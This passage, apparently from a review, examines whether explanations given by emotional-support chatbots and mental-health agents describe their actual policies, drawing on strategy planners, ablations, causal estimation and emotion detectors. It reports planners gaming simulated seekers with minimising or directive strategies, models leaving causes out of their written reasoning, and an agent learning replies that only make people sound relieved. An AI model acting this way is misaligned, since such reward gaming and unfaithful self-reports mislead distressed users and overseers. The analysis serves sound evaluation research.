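R = format × (1 + emotion + strategy)

Each term is 1 if correct and 0 if not, so a well-formatted answer scores 1 with both labels wrong, 2 with one right and 3 with both right. The correct emotion comes from the dataset, but DeepSeek-R1 generated the strategy labels and three language models graded their quality, so a "correct" strategy is one that matches another model's label.

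The chatbot named the same emotion as the dataset's label in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent for the best earlier system. An explanation taken from its reasoning would therefore start with an emotion that differs from the label about four times in ten. The dataset has 32 emotions, so some of these mismatches will be between similar emotions.

| System | Source of the reward | What the reward checks in the written reasoning |
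|---|---|---|
| straQ* | GPT-4's scores or human supporters' choices | Nothing, since it writes none |
| RLFF-ESC | A model trained on simulated conversations | Format |
| CARE | Human supporters' choices | Format, order of steps, final strategy |
| STRIDE-ED | The dataset's emotions and DeepSeek-R1's strategies | Format, emotion, strategy |

Reinforcement learning raised CARE's rate of picking the recorded strategy from 28.6 to 30.3 per cent. A model trained on the same dataset without reasoning picked it 26.4 per cent of the time. The straQ* planners picked it over 40 per cent of the time without writing any reasoning, although the two experiments differ in other ways. Three judges with PhD-level expertise in psychology preferred CARE's replies to those of the model without reasoning in 84 per cent of comparisons. They were judging the replies, so their preference is not evidence that the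 reasoning is faithful.

### What does a strategy label explain?

A strategy label describes what a reply is supposed to do. "I asked you a question because my strategy was to ask a question" is true, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot didn't offer advice. *ESC-Skills*, which proposes finer-grained support skills, criticises coarse strategy labels for offering limited interpretability.

In a system with a separate planner, the strategy label can still help determine the reply. Explaining the reply then requires explaining why the planner chose the label and checking whether the label affected the wording. The post-hoc methods described earlier could help explain the planner's choice, for instance by finding the smallest change to the seeker's message that would change the label. Two checks can test the label's effect on the wording.

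One way to check strategy labels is to have people name the strategy in each reply without seeing its label. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a related figure in *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*. They instructed language models to use inappropriate strategies, such as minimising the seeker's problem, and checked 100 samples per task. In emotional support, the models followed the instruction about 81 per cent of the time, so the label would have been wrong for nearly one reply in five. The rate may be higher for ordinary strategies, because these prompts had to get round the models' safety training.

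Some developers work on this weakness directly. *ESCA* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve the prompts that tell the writer how to express a strategy. *DecoupledESC* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains the strategy and the reply separately.

The other check is to change the label while keeping the conversation the same. A tester might generate ten replies with the label "question" and ten with "providing suggestions", then ask people to sort them into two piles. If people sort only about half correctly, the label isn't affecting the replies. The tester needs several replies per label because a language model usually words its reply differently each time, even for the same input. Labels also overlap. "Have you thought about calling a friend?" is both a question and a suggestion, so the reply could barely change when the label does.

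The satisfaction ratings for straQ* are indirect evidence that labels can affect replies. Wang and colleagues tested both planners with the same fine-tuned writing model, and the average ratings were 3.66 and 3.13. Unless the gap is noise, the choice of labels must have changed the replies, but this doesn't show that the label shaped any particular reply.

### Does the planner favour some strategies whatever the user says?

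A planner that reassures nearly everyone could attach a different reason to each reply. It might list one person's grief and another's exam results, when the replies come mainly from its general tendency to reassure.

Huang, Yang and colleagues measured this habit, which they call preference bias, in four planners. Their score compares the strategies a planner selects with those that suit the context, and a higher score means a stronger bias. They tested each planner with three language models and compared it with a plain prompt that asks the model to pick the best strategy.

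| Method | GPT-4.1 | LLaMA-3 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.38 | 1.54 | 0.73 |
| PPDPP (reinforcement learning) | 1.61 | 1.95 | 0.80 |
| TRIP (reinforcement learning) | 1.80 | 2.16 | 1.28 |
| GDPZero (search) | 1.20 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| DPDP (search plus a learned policy) | 1.32 | 1.38 | 0.55 |

*Preference bias in emotional support conversations, from Huang, Yang and colleagues.*

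Both planners that rely on reinforcement learning increased the bias with every language model. The two that search through possible continuations reduced it, but they also used a less varied mix of strategies than the plain prompt. With GPT-4.1, GDPZero scored 0.61 for variety (Shannon entropy), compared with 1.32 for the plain prompt. Using two strategies equally often would score higher than 0.61.

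To find the source of the bias, Huang, Yang and colleagues changed which language model played the supporter, the seeker and the critic, in 27 combinations for each planner and task. They then compared the resulting mixes of strategies on a scale where 1 means identical. Changing the simulated seeker in emotional support lowered the similarity to between 0.1 and 0.3. Changing the supporter typically gave 0.5 to 0.7, and changing the critic gave about 0.8. (Their discussion also claims that the critic matters a great deal in emotional support, which is hard to square with 0.8.)

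An honest answer to "Why did you reassure me?" might therefore have to mention that the simulated seeker used in training responded well to reassurance. The straQ* results fit this account. That planner learned from recorded rather than simulated conversations, and its bias scores were 0.57 and 0.80, compared with 1.61 for the language model without a planner. The difference in training data is only one possible reason, since the planners differ in many other ways.

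Bias in emotional support was higher in all twelve comparisons when the simulated seekers had varied personalities, but Huang, Yang and colleagues report that the overall difference wasn't statistically significant. Their claim that varied personalities make the bias worse is therefore stronger than their test supports.

They also let planners choose bad strategies, including minimising, interrupting, confronting and giving orders. With GPT-4.1 running the simulation, two planners increasingly used such strategies over ten rounds of training. Planners that told seekers what to do or played down their problems also tended to have higher success rates. A chatbot trained this way could truthfully explain that it used a strategy because it had worked before, even though it had worked only on a program that agrees unusually readily.

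A planner that favours one strategy overall may still vary its replies with the seeker's situation. Suppose a planner reassures seekers in 70 per cent of turns, and grief and work stress come up equally often. If the rate is 70 per cent for both topics, the topic makes no difference. If it is 95 per cent for grief and 45 per cent for work stress, the overall rate is still 70 per cent, but the topic matters a lot. To check an explanation that mentions grief, an auditor needs the separate rate for each topic, and preferably pairs of conversations that differ only in topic.

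### Does the written reasoning drive the reply?

Zhu and colleagues removed each of CARE's four steps in turn and measured how often the chatbot still picked the recorded strategy.

| Version of CARE | Picks the recorded strategy |
|---|---|
| All four steps | 30.29% |
| Without the situation | 30.05% |
| Without the seeker's beliefs | 30.09% |
| Without the emotion | 30.12% |
| Without the support plan | 29.60% |
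| Without any steps | 26.32% |

*Results from Zhu and colleagues.*

Writing some reasoning first helps with this measure, but the emotion step accounts for less than a fifth of a percentage point. An explanation such as "I reassured you because you felt ashamed" relies on that step. The effect might be small only because the situation step also records emotional cues and could supply the same information. An average can also stay the same while many individual choices change. The result for the support plan is harder to interpret because the chatbot names its strategy in that step, and Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they identified the strategy without it.

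The steps in STRIDE-ED seem to affect the wording of its replies. A score for word overlap with human replies fell from 24.7 to 23.6 without the emotion step and to 22.4 without the strategy step. But these experiments compare versions of the system, so they don't show whether the steps explain the particular reply a user wants to understand.

A more direct test is to edit the reasoning and let the same chatbot continue from there. If changing "ashamed" to "angry" leaves the plan and reply the same, the word made no difference to that reply. If they change, the word had some influence, though the reasoning may still omit a more important cause.

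Testers can check whether a chatbot's stated reasoning omits a cause of its reply by introducing a cause themselves. When testers add a hint to exam-style questions, language models sometimes follow it towards an answer but never mention it in their reasoning. In an emotional support conversation, testers could add an early line in which the seeker praises practical advice. If the chatbot makes suggestions only when that line is present, but attributes them entirely to the seeker's shame, its reasoning has omitted the line's influence.

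Reasoning can also change how people judge a reply. In an example about a lost job, Zhu and colleagues print replies from a human supporter and from CARE that are almost word for word the same. Both advise the seeker not to worry too much and to focus on finding a job. They fault the human reply for playing down the concern, but praise CARE's for challenging a distorted belief. They also credit CARE with the sentence "I do not think that is true", which doesn't appear in the reply they print. If researchers can read a reasoning process into a reply, a distressed user who sees four reasoning steps above it probably can too.

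### Estimating causes from recorded conversations

Wang, Zhenyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal-ESC* that written reasoning, though readable, hides how features of a conversation lead to effective strategies. They also argue that current systems perform poorly when new conversations differ from the training data.

The planner uses features of what people said, rather than the raw conversation directly, and estimates the causal effect of those features on the choice of strategy. A language model then turns the chosen strategy into a natural reply. The estimate uses a method called doubly robust learning. As an invented example, suppose the feature is whether a seeker's message expresses hopelessness, and the records contain 2,000 turns.

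| Stage of conversation | Hopeless messages | Supporter reassured | Other messages | Supporter reassured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 200 | 60 (30%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Late | 600 | 360 (60%) | 400 | 160 (40%) |

At each stage, hopelessness raises the chance of reassurance by 20 percentage points. If an analyst ignores the stage, the reassurance rates are 420 out of 800 (52.5 per cent) for hopeless messages and 240 out of 1,200 (20 per cent) for the others, a gap of 32.5 points. This gap overstates the effect of hopelessness because most hopeless messages come late, when supporters reassure people more often anyway.

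Doubly robust learning combines two models. The outcome model predicts how often supporters reassure, with hopelessness, m₁(x), and without it, m₀(x). The propensity model, e(x), predicts how likely a message is to express hopelessness. Here x stands for the other recorded facts, in this case the stage. T is 1 for a hopeless message and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 if the supporter reassured and 0 otherwise:

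effect = average of [m₁(x) − m₀(x) + T(Y − m₁(x)) / e(x) − (1 − T)(Y − m₀(x)) / (1 − e(x))]

The first two terms are the outcome model's estimate, and the others correct it using the model's errors. Suppose the outcome model ignores the stage and always predicts 52.5 and 20 per cent. If the propensity model is right (0.2 early and 0.6 late), the corrections change those predictions to 45 and 25 per cent, and the estimated effect is 20 points. If the outcome model is right but the propensity model wrongly uses 0.4 throughout, the outcome model's errors cancel out and the estimate is again 20 points. The method is called doubly robust because it gives the right effect if either model is right. If both ignore the stage, the estimate is 32.5 points.

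If nobody recorded the stage, both models will omit it. The remaining data wouldn't show the mistake, so analysts have to assume they recorded everything important that affects both the feature and the choice. This assumption is more plausible in a text chat than in a hospital, because the transcript includes nearly everything the supporter saw of the seeker. But it doesn't include the supporter's instructions, experience or patience that evening. Reducing the conversation to features can also discard information in the transcript, such as a bereavement mentioned ten turns earlier.

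Timing is another problem. freeCodeCamp's tutorial *Doubly Robust Estimation for LLM Product Experiments* warns that logged features may result from the decision being studied. For example, a distress score based on a whole conversation partly reflects how the seeker reacted to the supporter's reply.

The method also needs comparable messages with and without the feature. If every late message expressed hopelessness, e(x) would be 1 for those messages, and the last term would divide by zero. This problem seems unavoidable with text, because a message's words determine whether it expresses hopelessness. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) proposes a learned summary of the text that keeps whatever could distort the comparison and drops what only reveals whether the feature is present. The choice of summary matters. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael show in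 *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* that an estimate for one feature depends on how the analyst represents the rest of the text.

An explanation can be faithful to the planner even when it relies on a distorted estimate. If the planner reassures people because the hopelessness feature has a large weight, "I chose reassurance because you sounded hopeless" correctly describes its choice, whether the true effect on human supporters is 20 points or 32.5. The causal assumptions matter for the further claim that hopelessness leads human supporters to reassure. Neither claim implies that reassurance helps. Testing that would require records that include an outcome for the seeker. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences* (2024) comes closer to such a test by applying a doubly robust method to texts paired with measurements of how readers responded.

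*Causal-ESC* reports that its system beats the strongest competitors in empathy and helpfulness. Its evidence includes a statistic called Outcome R² and a "human-like evaluation". R² measures how well a model predicts an outcome, and a model can predict supporters' choices well even if it attributes to hopelessness an effect actually caused by the stage of the conversation. If "human-like" means that language models replaced human raters, the ratings have the same weakness as GPT-4o's evaluations of itself. The final rewriting step also remains opaque, so even a fully explained strategy needs the label checks described above before it can explain the words the person reads.

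### Changing an emotion inside the model

Testers can also intervene on the language model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. They could record the activity while the model reads messages that express hopelessness and similar messages that don't, then subtract the second average from the first to get a pattern. Adding this pattern to the activity while the model handles a neutral message, or removing it while the model handles a hopeless one, would show whether it affects the choice of strategy. They should also add a random pattern of the same size for comparison, since any large disturbance might change the reply.

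The seeker's emotion is hard to separate from the emotional tone of the reply because language models use related patterns for both. Altering one of these patterns can make the text gloomier or more cheerful. If removing "hopelessness" produces a brighter reply, the model may have changed its estimate of the seeker's emotion, or it may have been unable to write anything sad. Asking the altered model to name the seeker's emotion in one word would help separate these possibilities. If it now answers "calm" but still chooses reassurance, hopelessness probably wasn't the reason for the reassurance, even if it appears as the reason in the written reasoning.

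## How can we test whether an explanation describes the policy?

Whatever method produces an explanation, testers have to check it against the policy's own behaviour, and they have three main ways to do so. The weakest test compares the policy's choices with those of a simple copy. A stronger test changes the facts that the explanation cites and runs the policy again. The strongest uses the explanation to predict what the policy will do in new states. All three check only what the explanation claims about the policy's choice, so an explanation that passes them can still be wrong about how the person feels or whether the message helps.

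### Does a simple copy choose the same actions?

When the explanation is a simple model that imitates the policy, researchers usually report how often the two agree. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, define this agreement as the percentage of states in which the model and the policy choose the same action.

Some policies are easy to match. In two of the games that Qian and colleagues used, one agent took the same action at every step, so every copy matched it. Something similar could happen in mental health. At its most cautious setting, the student-monitoring agent of Huang, Ji and Cheng escalated in 96.9 per cent of simulated weeks. A copy that always escalates would score 96.9 per cent and explain nothing about any student. A copy's score therefore means little unless it is well above the score for always guessing the most common action.

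A copy can also score high agreement for the wrong reason when two facts tend to occur together. Suppose that 45 per cent of one person's mornings follow both low mood and short sleep, 45 per cent follow neither, 5 per cent follow low mood alone, and 5 per cent follow short sleep alone. One copy of the example policy uses only sleep. It sends the breathing exercise after a short night and an activity suggestion after a normal one, and agrees with the policy on 90 per cent of mornings. A copy that uses only mood agrees on 95 per cent. The scores are close even though mood alone determines whether the policy sends the exercise.

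*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among eleven language models that answered yes-or-no questions about short passages. It measured how closely pairs of models agreed in their answers and in how deleting each sentence affected those answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the median pair scored 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences. Part of the agreement on answers arose because both models tended to answer correctly. A copy trained to imitate a policy might match the effects better than these independent models did, but its agreement on answers wouldn't show whether it did.

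Chlenski and colleagues also compared the models' attention patterns, which record how much weight a model gives each part of the text. The patterns were very similar across models (0.90 for the median pair), but they explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how much each sentence mattered. An internal signal can therefore be similar across models and still be a poor guide to what drove an answer.

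Measuring agreement as a percentage of states gives every disagreement the same weight. In a spacecraft-landing game, Qian and colleagues made a decision tree that agreed with one agent in 78.0 per cent of states but earned only 45.6 per cent of its reward. A copy based on logistic regression agreed in 73.0 per cent of states and earned 198.4 per cent of the agent's reward. They conclude that reward is the better measure. That makes sense if the copy will replace the agent, but less sense if it is meant to explain the agent, because a copy that earns nearly twice the agent's reward must be choosing differently in states that affect the reward.

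A close copy of the agent isn't necessarily a good guide to what helps patients either. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that simple copies of prediction networks could match them closely yet lose the extra accuracy that made the networks worth using. Some copies predicted worse than simple models fitted directly to the data. A clinic that wants to know what helps its patients might therefore learn more by analysing its records than by copying the agent.

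A measured rate of agreement also applies only to the conditions tested. *xSRL* (2024) reports that, for one agent under attack, agreement between explanation and action fell to 42.8 per cent. A crisis, like an attack, can produce states missing from the ordinary weeks used to fit a copy. If crises make up 1 per cent of mornings, a copy that is wrong about every crisis can still agree with the policy on 99 per cent of mornings.

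### Does changing the cited fact change the choice?

To test a reason, the tester changes the fact it cites, keeps everything else the same and runs the policy again. In the message example, on the morning after low mood and short sleep (L = S = 1), changing sleep doesn't change the choice, but changing mood switches it to no message. "Because you slept badly" is therefore a false explanation of this policy, even if it sounds plausible.

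Like hiding one feature at a time, this test can miss a reason when another reason would lead to the same choice. If a policy sends the exercise after either low mood or short sleep, then on a morning with both, the tester has to change both facts together to see that they matter.

Chance also complicates the test. Under Thompson sampling, the agent in the earlier example had a 60 per cent probability of sending the exercise instead of no message in the first week, and 84 per cent later. If the tester changes low mood to better mood and the agent's uncertainty stays the same, those probabilities fall to 45 and 31 per cent. Mood therefore made only a modest difference in the first week, and "because your mood was low" would overstate its effect. A tester who can read the probabilities will notice this immediately, but one who sees only the messages would need about 170 runs of each version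 to have a good chance of detecting the first-week difference.

To test an explanation of a choice, it is better to measure the choice itself than the agent's performance, because performance can stay almost the same when the choice changes. For example, the shorter decision tree did not use sleep and performed almost as well on average, but it changed the night-shift worker's messages. Researchers often measure performance, however. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they commonly remove the features that an explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance drops. They may also remove the features marked as unimportant and check that performance barely changes.

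Removing an input can also change a policy's behavior because the policy was never trained with that input missing. It may behave strangely when a mood rating is blank, for example. Qian and colleagues warn that masking features can create states unlike those in the policy's training. Substituting a realistic value, such as the same person's rating from another morning, avoids some of this problem.

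### Testing heat maps by changing the game

An early set of experiments used such changes to test saliency maps, the heat maps that mark which parts of a screen most affect a game-playing agent's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on these maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

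Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of this kind in versions of Atari games that let them move objects and alter the score.

In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. A popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, and the map did highlight a tunnel. The researchers tested this explanation by moving the bricks sideways. If it were right, the highlight should have followed the tunnel, but it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right.

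In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as fixing it at one number or repeatedly resetting it to zero. These changes hurt the agent's play to different degrees, but the map highlighted the score about as strongly each time. The score evidently affected the agent, but the map didn't show how much.

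The last explanation was that the agent watched for nearby enemies, because they looked brighter to people viewing the maps. Over 1,000 frames, however, the researchers found no substantial link between an enemy's distance and its brightness, and moving enemies closer had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't confirm them. They used two games and one training algorithm, so their results show that the maps can mislead, but not how often they do.

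### Does the explanation predict new choices?

In a prediction test, someone uses the explanation to predict what the policy will do in states they haven't seen, and the tester runs the policy to check. In the message example, "because you slept badly" implies that the policy would not offer the exercise after a normal night, but would still offer it after a short night if the user's mood were better. Both predictions are wrong, whereas "because your mood was low" leads to correct predictions in both cases.

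Even so, the true explanation doesn't reveal whether, after a better day, the agent would suggest an activity or send nothing. Someone asked to name the exact action would have to guess, and a wrong guess would lower the explanation's score. The test therefore measures completeness as well as truth.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) test whether explanations correctly predict what a policy will do. They used Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, and trained three policies with different rewards. One looked for diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. The test has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a state and a question such as "Why does the model collect wood?" A language model uses each explanation to make five predictions about how the policy will act if the state is changed in a particular way.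 The researchers then run the policy on the changed states, and the score is the share of predictions that were correct.

They used this test to evaluate a system that checks its own explanations. A language model drafts an answer using explanation tools, splits it into claims, and tests the doubtful ones by changing the state and running the policy. It then removes or rewrites the claims that fail.

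| Source of the explanation | Predictions that came true | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, no checking | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, after rereading and revising its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, after testing claims on the policy | 0.46 | 0.97 |

*Selected results from Kim and colleagues, on scales from 0 to 1.*

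A fluent explanation can still be false. The model without tools wrote almost perfectly, but only 14 per cent of the predictions from its explanations were correct. Having the model reread its explanations didn't help, presumably because a model that finds its false claim plausible the first time is likely to find it plausible again. Testing the claims against the policy did help. In a separate comparison that started from identical drafts, testing beat rereading in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

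Kim and colleagues point out that the score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46 per cent of the statements were true. Each explanation is tested on different predictions, so one with a few simple claims may get an easier test. The system also checks its drafts with the same kind of change that the test uses for scoring, which probably gives it an advantage. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give a rival system the same number of extra queries, and that no people took part. When a smaller language model wrote the predictions, the system's score fell to 0.28, though it still came first.

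They also found that an explanation based only on general knowledge can seem faithful. On three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model with no access to the target model scored 0.74, where chance is 0.5. Their own system scored 0.70. They then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the target models. The language model's score fell to 0.60 according to the paper's table, or 0.68 according to its text, while their system scored 0.71.

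This problem is especially likely in mental health, because almost anyone could guess that an app will offer something soothing after a bad day. Testers should therefore also collect predictions from evaluators who haven't seen the explanation, and credit the explanation only with the improvement in accuracy over those predictions.

### Can people work out what an agent is trying to do?

People can make the predictions instead of a language model. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 participants to identify an agent's goal. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. Each participant saw four examples of each of four kinds of explanation and chose from the four goals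 each time, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in the agent's training | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Statement of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

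*Results from Towers and colleagues. The third column combines "confident" and "very confident" answers.*

Only the videos led to better-than-chance answers for every goal. The reward forecasts worked well mainly for the agent that was trying to lose a life, because only its forecasts included negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants were confident or very confident in 55 per cent of their answers about the next-action statements, but only 28 per cent of those confident answers were correct. They also rated their understanding of these statements almost as highly as their understanding of the videos, although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. So asking people whether an explanation makes sense to them can't replace testing what they learned from it.

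A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is false. The next-action statements described what the agent would do, but one move reveals little about a long-term goal. Other explanations may be accurate but hard to read. Towers and colleagues report that some participants found the explanations or the task confusing, and they didn't include attention checks during the survey. A tester can separate the two problems by first running the policy to check the explanation and then finding out whether people understand it.

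### How rarely do researchers test explanations with people?

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of a large database that found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Of these, 253 contained phrases that suggested an evaluation with people. Suh and colleagues read those 253 papers and found that 128 had carried one out, which is 0.7 per cent of the total.

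The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only titles and abstracts, and its phrases included "user evaluation" and "human feedback" but not "user study". Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would leave the figure at 7 per cent. But smaller surveys of explainable reinforcement learning found higher rates. One that Suh and colleagues cite found user tests in 8 of 25 papers, and one that Towers and colleagues cite found them in 16 of 74.

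Some of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether participants thought the method was explainable. A "yes" to that question is very weak evidence that the method is explainable, because self-ratings tracked accuracy poorly in the Ms. Pacman study.

The count doesn't show how many papers tested faithfulness by running the model, which researchers can do without participants. A paper can include a large user study even if its explanation is false.

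### What changes when the state describes a distressed person?

Games suit these tests because researchers can change almost anything and then continue playing. In Crafter, for example, Kim and colleagues could edit 104 named features. Such changes are harder to make in emotional settings, for several reasons.

If a tester changes one input and leaves a related one alone, the edited state may not describe any real person. Suppose an agent uses yesterday's mood rating and the average for the past seven days, including yesterday. If someone rated every day a 3 and the tester changes yesterday's rating to 8, the average should rise to about 3.7. If the tester leaves it at 3.0, the edited state describes someone whose other six days averaged about 2.2, so the test has changed more than yesterday's mood. Other combinations are impossible, such as a 9 yesterday and an average of 2 for the week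 on StayWell's scale from 1 to 9.

Text is harder to edit than ratings, because removing one thing from a message can remove another. Atrey and colleagues call an edit with this problem "fat-hand". For comparison, the tester can also make an edit that should make no difference. If the tester changes "my father died" to "my mother died" and the chatbot switches from reassurance to advice, its choice probably depends on more than grief.

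Testers should not change the agent's inputs while people are relying on the service. If a tester tells the agent that a distressed person is feeling fine, that person may not get a message they need. An agent that learns every morning would also learn from the false entry. It is safer to run a stored copy of the policy on recorded states, which sends no messages to anyone. The service must then keep each version of the policy, because the rule that chose Tuesday's message may have changed by Friday.

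Suppose an app has given the reason "because your mood was low" on 200 recorded mornings. For each morning, a tester could replace the low mood rating with a higher one from the same person, recalculate the averages and run the policy that was in use that day. If the choice changes on 150 mornings, the other 50 explanations are false unless a backup reason kept the choice the same, which the tester would need to check. The tester should also make the same replacement on mornings when the app gave a different reason. If the choice changes just as often there, the app's explanations don't distinguish the mornings when mood mattered from the others.

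Recorded states don't show what would have happened next. In the two-day example, the agent suggested an activity because it expected better sleep the following night. Testers can use a stored copy to show that the expected effect on sleep drove the choice, but to test an explanation of what the agent will do over several days, they need the person's reactions to each new message. This requires a simulated user, and Huang, Yang and colleagues' results suggest that an agent can make quite different choices when the simulated user changes.

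Records also contain few crises, and may contain none from people who stopped using the service when they felt worst. Clinicians could fill these gaps by writing pairs of synthetic cases that differ in one fact, such as whether the person lives alone. Other clinicians could judge whether both versions describe a believable patient before anyone sees what the agent chose. A fixed set of these cases would also give every explanation the same test, which Kim and colleagues suggest as a complement to their own method. But clinicians may imagine patients who are more articulate or more typical than the people who write to a chatbot.

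Some explanations cannot be tested because no believable edit changes only the fact they cite. Kim and colleagues' system marks such claims as inconclusive and either leaves them out or presents them as uncertain. Leaving them out is usually safer for a distressed reader, since people can easily overlook a "may" in a sentence about their own feelings.

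## Are the emotions cited in an explanation measured correctly?

Suppose an app scores a voice message for tension and sends a breathing exercise "because you seemed tense". When a tester lowers the score, the app stops sending the exercise, so the explanation correctly describes the choice. But the speaker was hoarse from a cold, not tense, and the app scored her hoarseness as tension. The explanation is wrong about how she felt, yet it passes the faithfulness test because that test takes the agent's state as given.

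### Three kinds of evidence about a feeling

| Evidence | What the agent receives | How it can mislead | Wording that fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The person's own rating or description | Slips, guarded answers, one digit for a mixed day | "You rated yesterday as 3." |
| Inference | A score computed from text, voice, a face or phone data | The same signal can go with different feelings | "Our program read your message as distressed. It is often wrong." |
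| Simulated score | A number from a language model playing a distressed person | No person had the feeling | "In training, a simulated person scored replies like this highly." |

Self-report is imperfect, and a daily mood rating doesn't measure the same thing as a symptom scale. But self-report is the natural standard for checking emotions inferred from typed text or from a face or voice, since nobody has better access to how a person feels than that person. European law treats inferences from a face or voice more strictly than inferences from typed text, though both can be wrong in the same way.

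### How well can a program infer a feeling?

The best-known dispute about such inferences concerns faces. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but not reliably enough to infer the feeling from the face. Expressions vary between cultures and situations, and a scowl may only mean that somebody is concentrating. In a companion article, *Mapping the Passions* (2019), Cowen, Sauter and colleagues argued that the debate had focused too narrowly on six emotions with one standard expression each, and that expressions carry more information when researchers consider many emotions and blends of them. Better programs may therefore be able to get more information from a face, but one that labels every scowl "angry" would still be unreliable.

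Sensors raise the same problem. A fast heartbeat can come from fear or from climbing stairs, and a phone that stays at home all day may belong to someone who is depressed, ill or working from home.

Text might seem easier, because people often write what they feel. Tan, Xiong and colleagues, in *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, tested how well programs could label the turns of nearly 2,000 Chinese and English conversations as positive or negative. Their own method matched the labels of three expert annotators about 75 per cent of the time in Chinese and 90 per cent in English. (They call this the best performance, but their results show GPT-4o slightly ahead in both languages.)

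These figures measure agreement with readers rather than with the people who had the feelings. The English conversations come from practice material for language learners and the Chinese ones from television shows, so nobody could be asked what they felt. Sorting text into positive and negative is also much easier than telling shame from anger.

The gap between languages matters for any comparison that uses the detector. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o play distressed users and tracked the simulated users' mood over 40 turns with each of 18 chatbots. With 17 of them, average mood was lower in Chinese than in English, and Tan and colleagues concluded that the chatbots give better long-term support in English. Some of that difference may come from the detector rather than the chatbots.

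Groups who share a language can also differ. Rai and colleagues found in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024) that frequent use of "I" was associated with depression among white Americans but not among Black Americans. An agent that relied on this cue would give the two groups explanations of very different quality, even if it applied the same rule to both.

### Why most alarms can be false

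A detector's accuracy doesn't show how often its alarms are right, because that also depends on how common distress is. Suppose people are distressed on 10 per cent of days, and a detector flags 80 per cent of those days (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm on 90 per cent of the others (its specificity). Over 100 days, it would raise on average 8 correct alarms and 9 false ones, so more than half of its alarms would be wrong.

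| | Distressed days | Other days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Invented figures for 1,000 days.*

Only 80 of the 170 alarms are right, or about 47 per cent. If the app explains every message that follows an alarm with "because you were distressed", most of those explanations make a false claim about the person, even though every one may be faithful. The detector is right on 89 per cent of days overall, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 90 per cent.

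With p for the share of distressed days, the calculation is

share of alarms that are right = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The same detector would do much better in a clinic where people are distressed on 30 per cent of days, with 77 per cent of its alarms right. Among people who are distressed on only 2 per cent of days, the figure would fall to 14 per cent. A developer who tests a detector on patients and then sells it to the general public should expect a much larger share of the explanations that cite distress to be false.

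Unequal accuracy also has a large effect. If a detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of distressed days and 90 per cent of other days, and 10 per cent of days are distressed, half its alarms are right. At 75 per cent accuracy, only a quarter are. Chinese speakers would therefore get three false explanations for every true one if the accuracy figures of Tan and colleagues held equally for both kinds of day, though overall figures can't show whether they do.

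A second alarm on the same day would raise the 47 per cent in the main example to 88 per cent if the two errors were unrelated. But they will often be related, as with the woman with a cold, who will be just as hoarse in her next message.

### Misreading people in the reward

An agent can use the same kind of detector for its reward, counting a reply as a success when the person no longer seems distressed. Suppose 100 distressed people receive reply A and another 100 receive reply B. The detector then labels each person as relieved or still distressed.

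| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| People who really feel relieved | 50 | 40 |
| Read as relieved, with the error rates above | 55 | 48 |
| Read as relieved, if people hide their distress after reply B | 55 | 66 |

*Invented figures.*

In the second row, the detector makes the same kinds of error after both replies. Reply A's lead shrinks from 10 people to 7, so the agent needs more data, but it will still learn to prefer A.

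Errors in a reward do the most harm when the agent's own actions can cause them. In the last row, B is a cheerful message that people tend to answer with "Thanks, I'm fine", so the detector now misses half of those who are still distressed, and B looks better. The agent learns to send the reply that makes people sound relieved, and the explanation "people tend to feel better after this" is false however much data the agent collects.

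### Emotion scores from a simulated person

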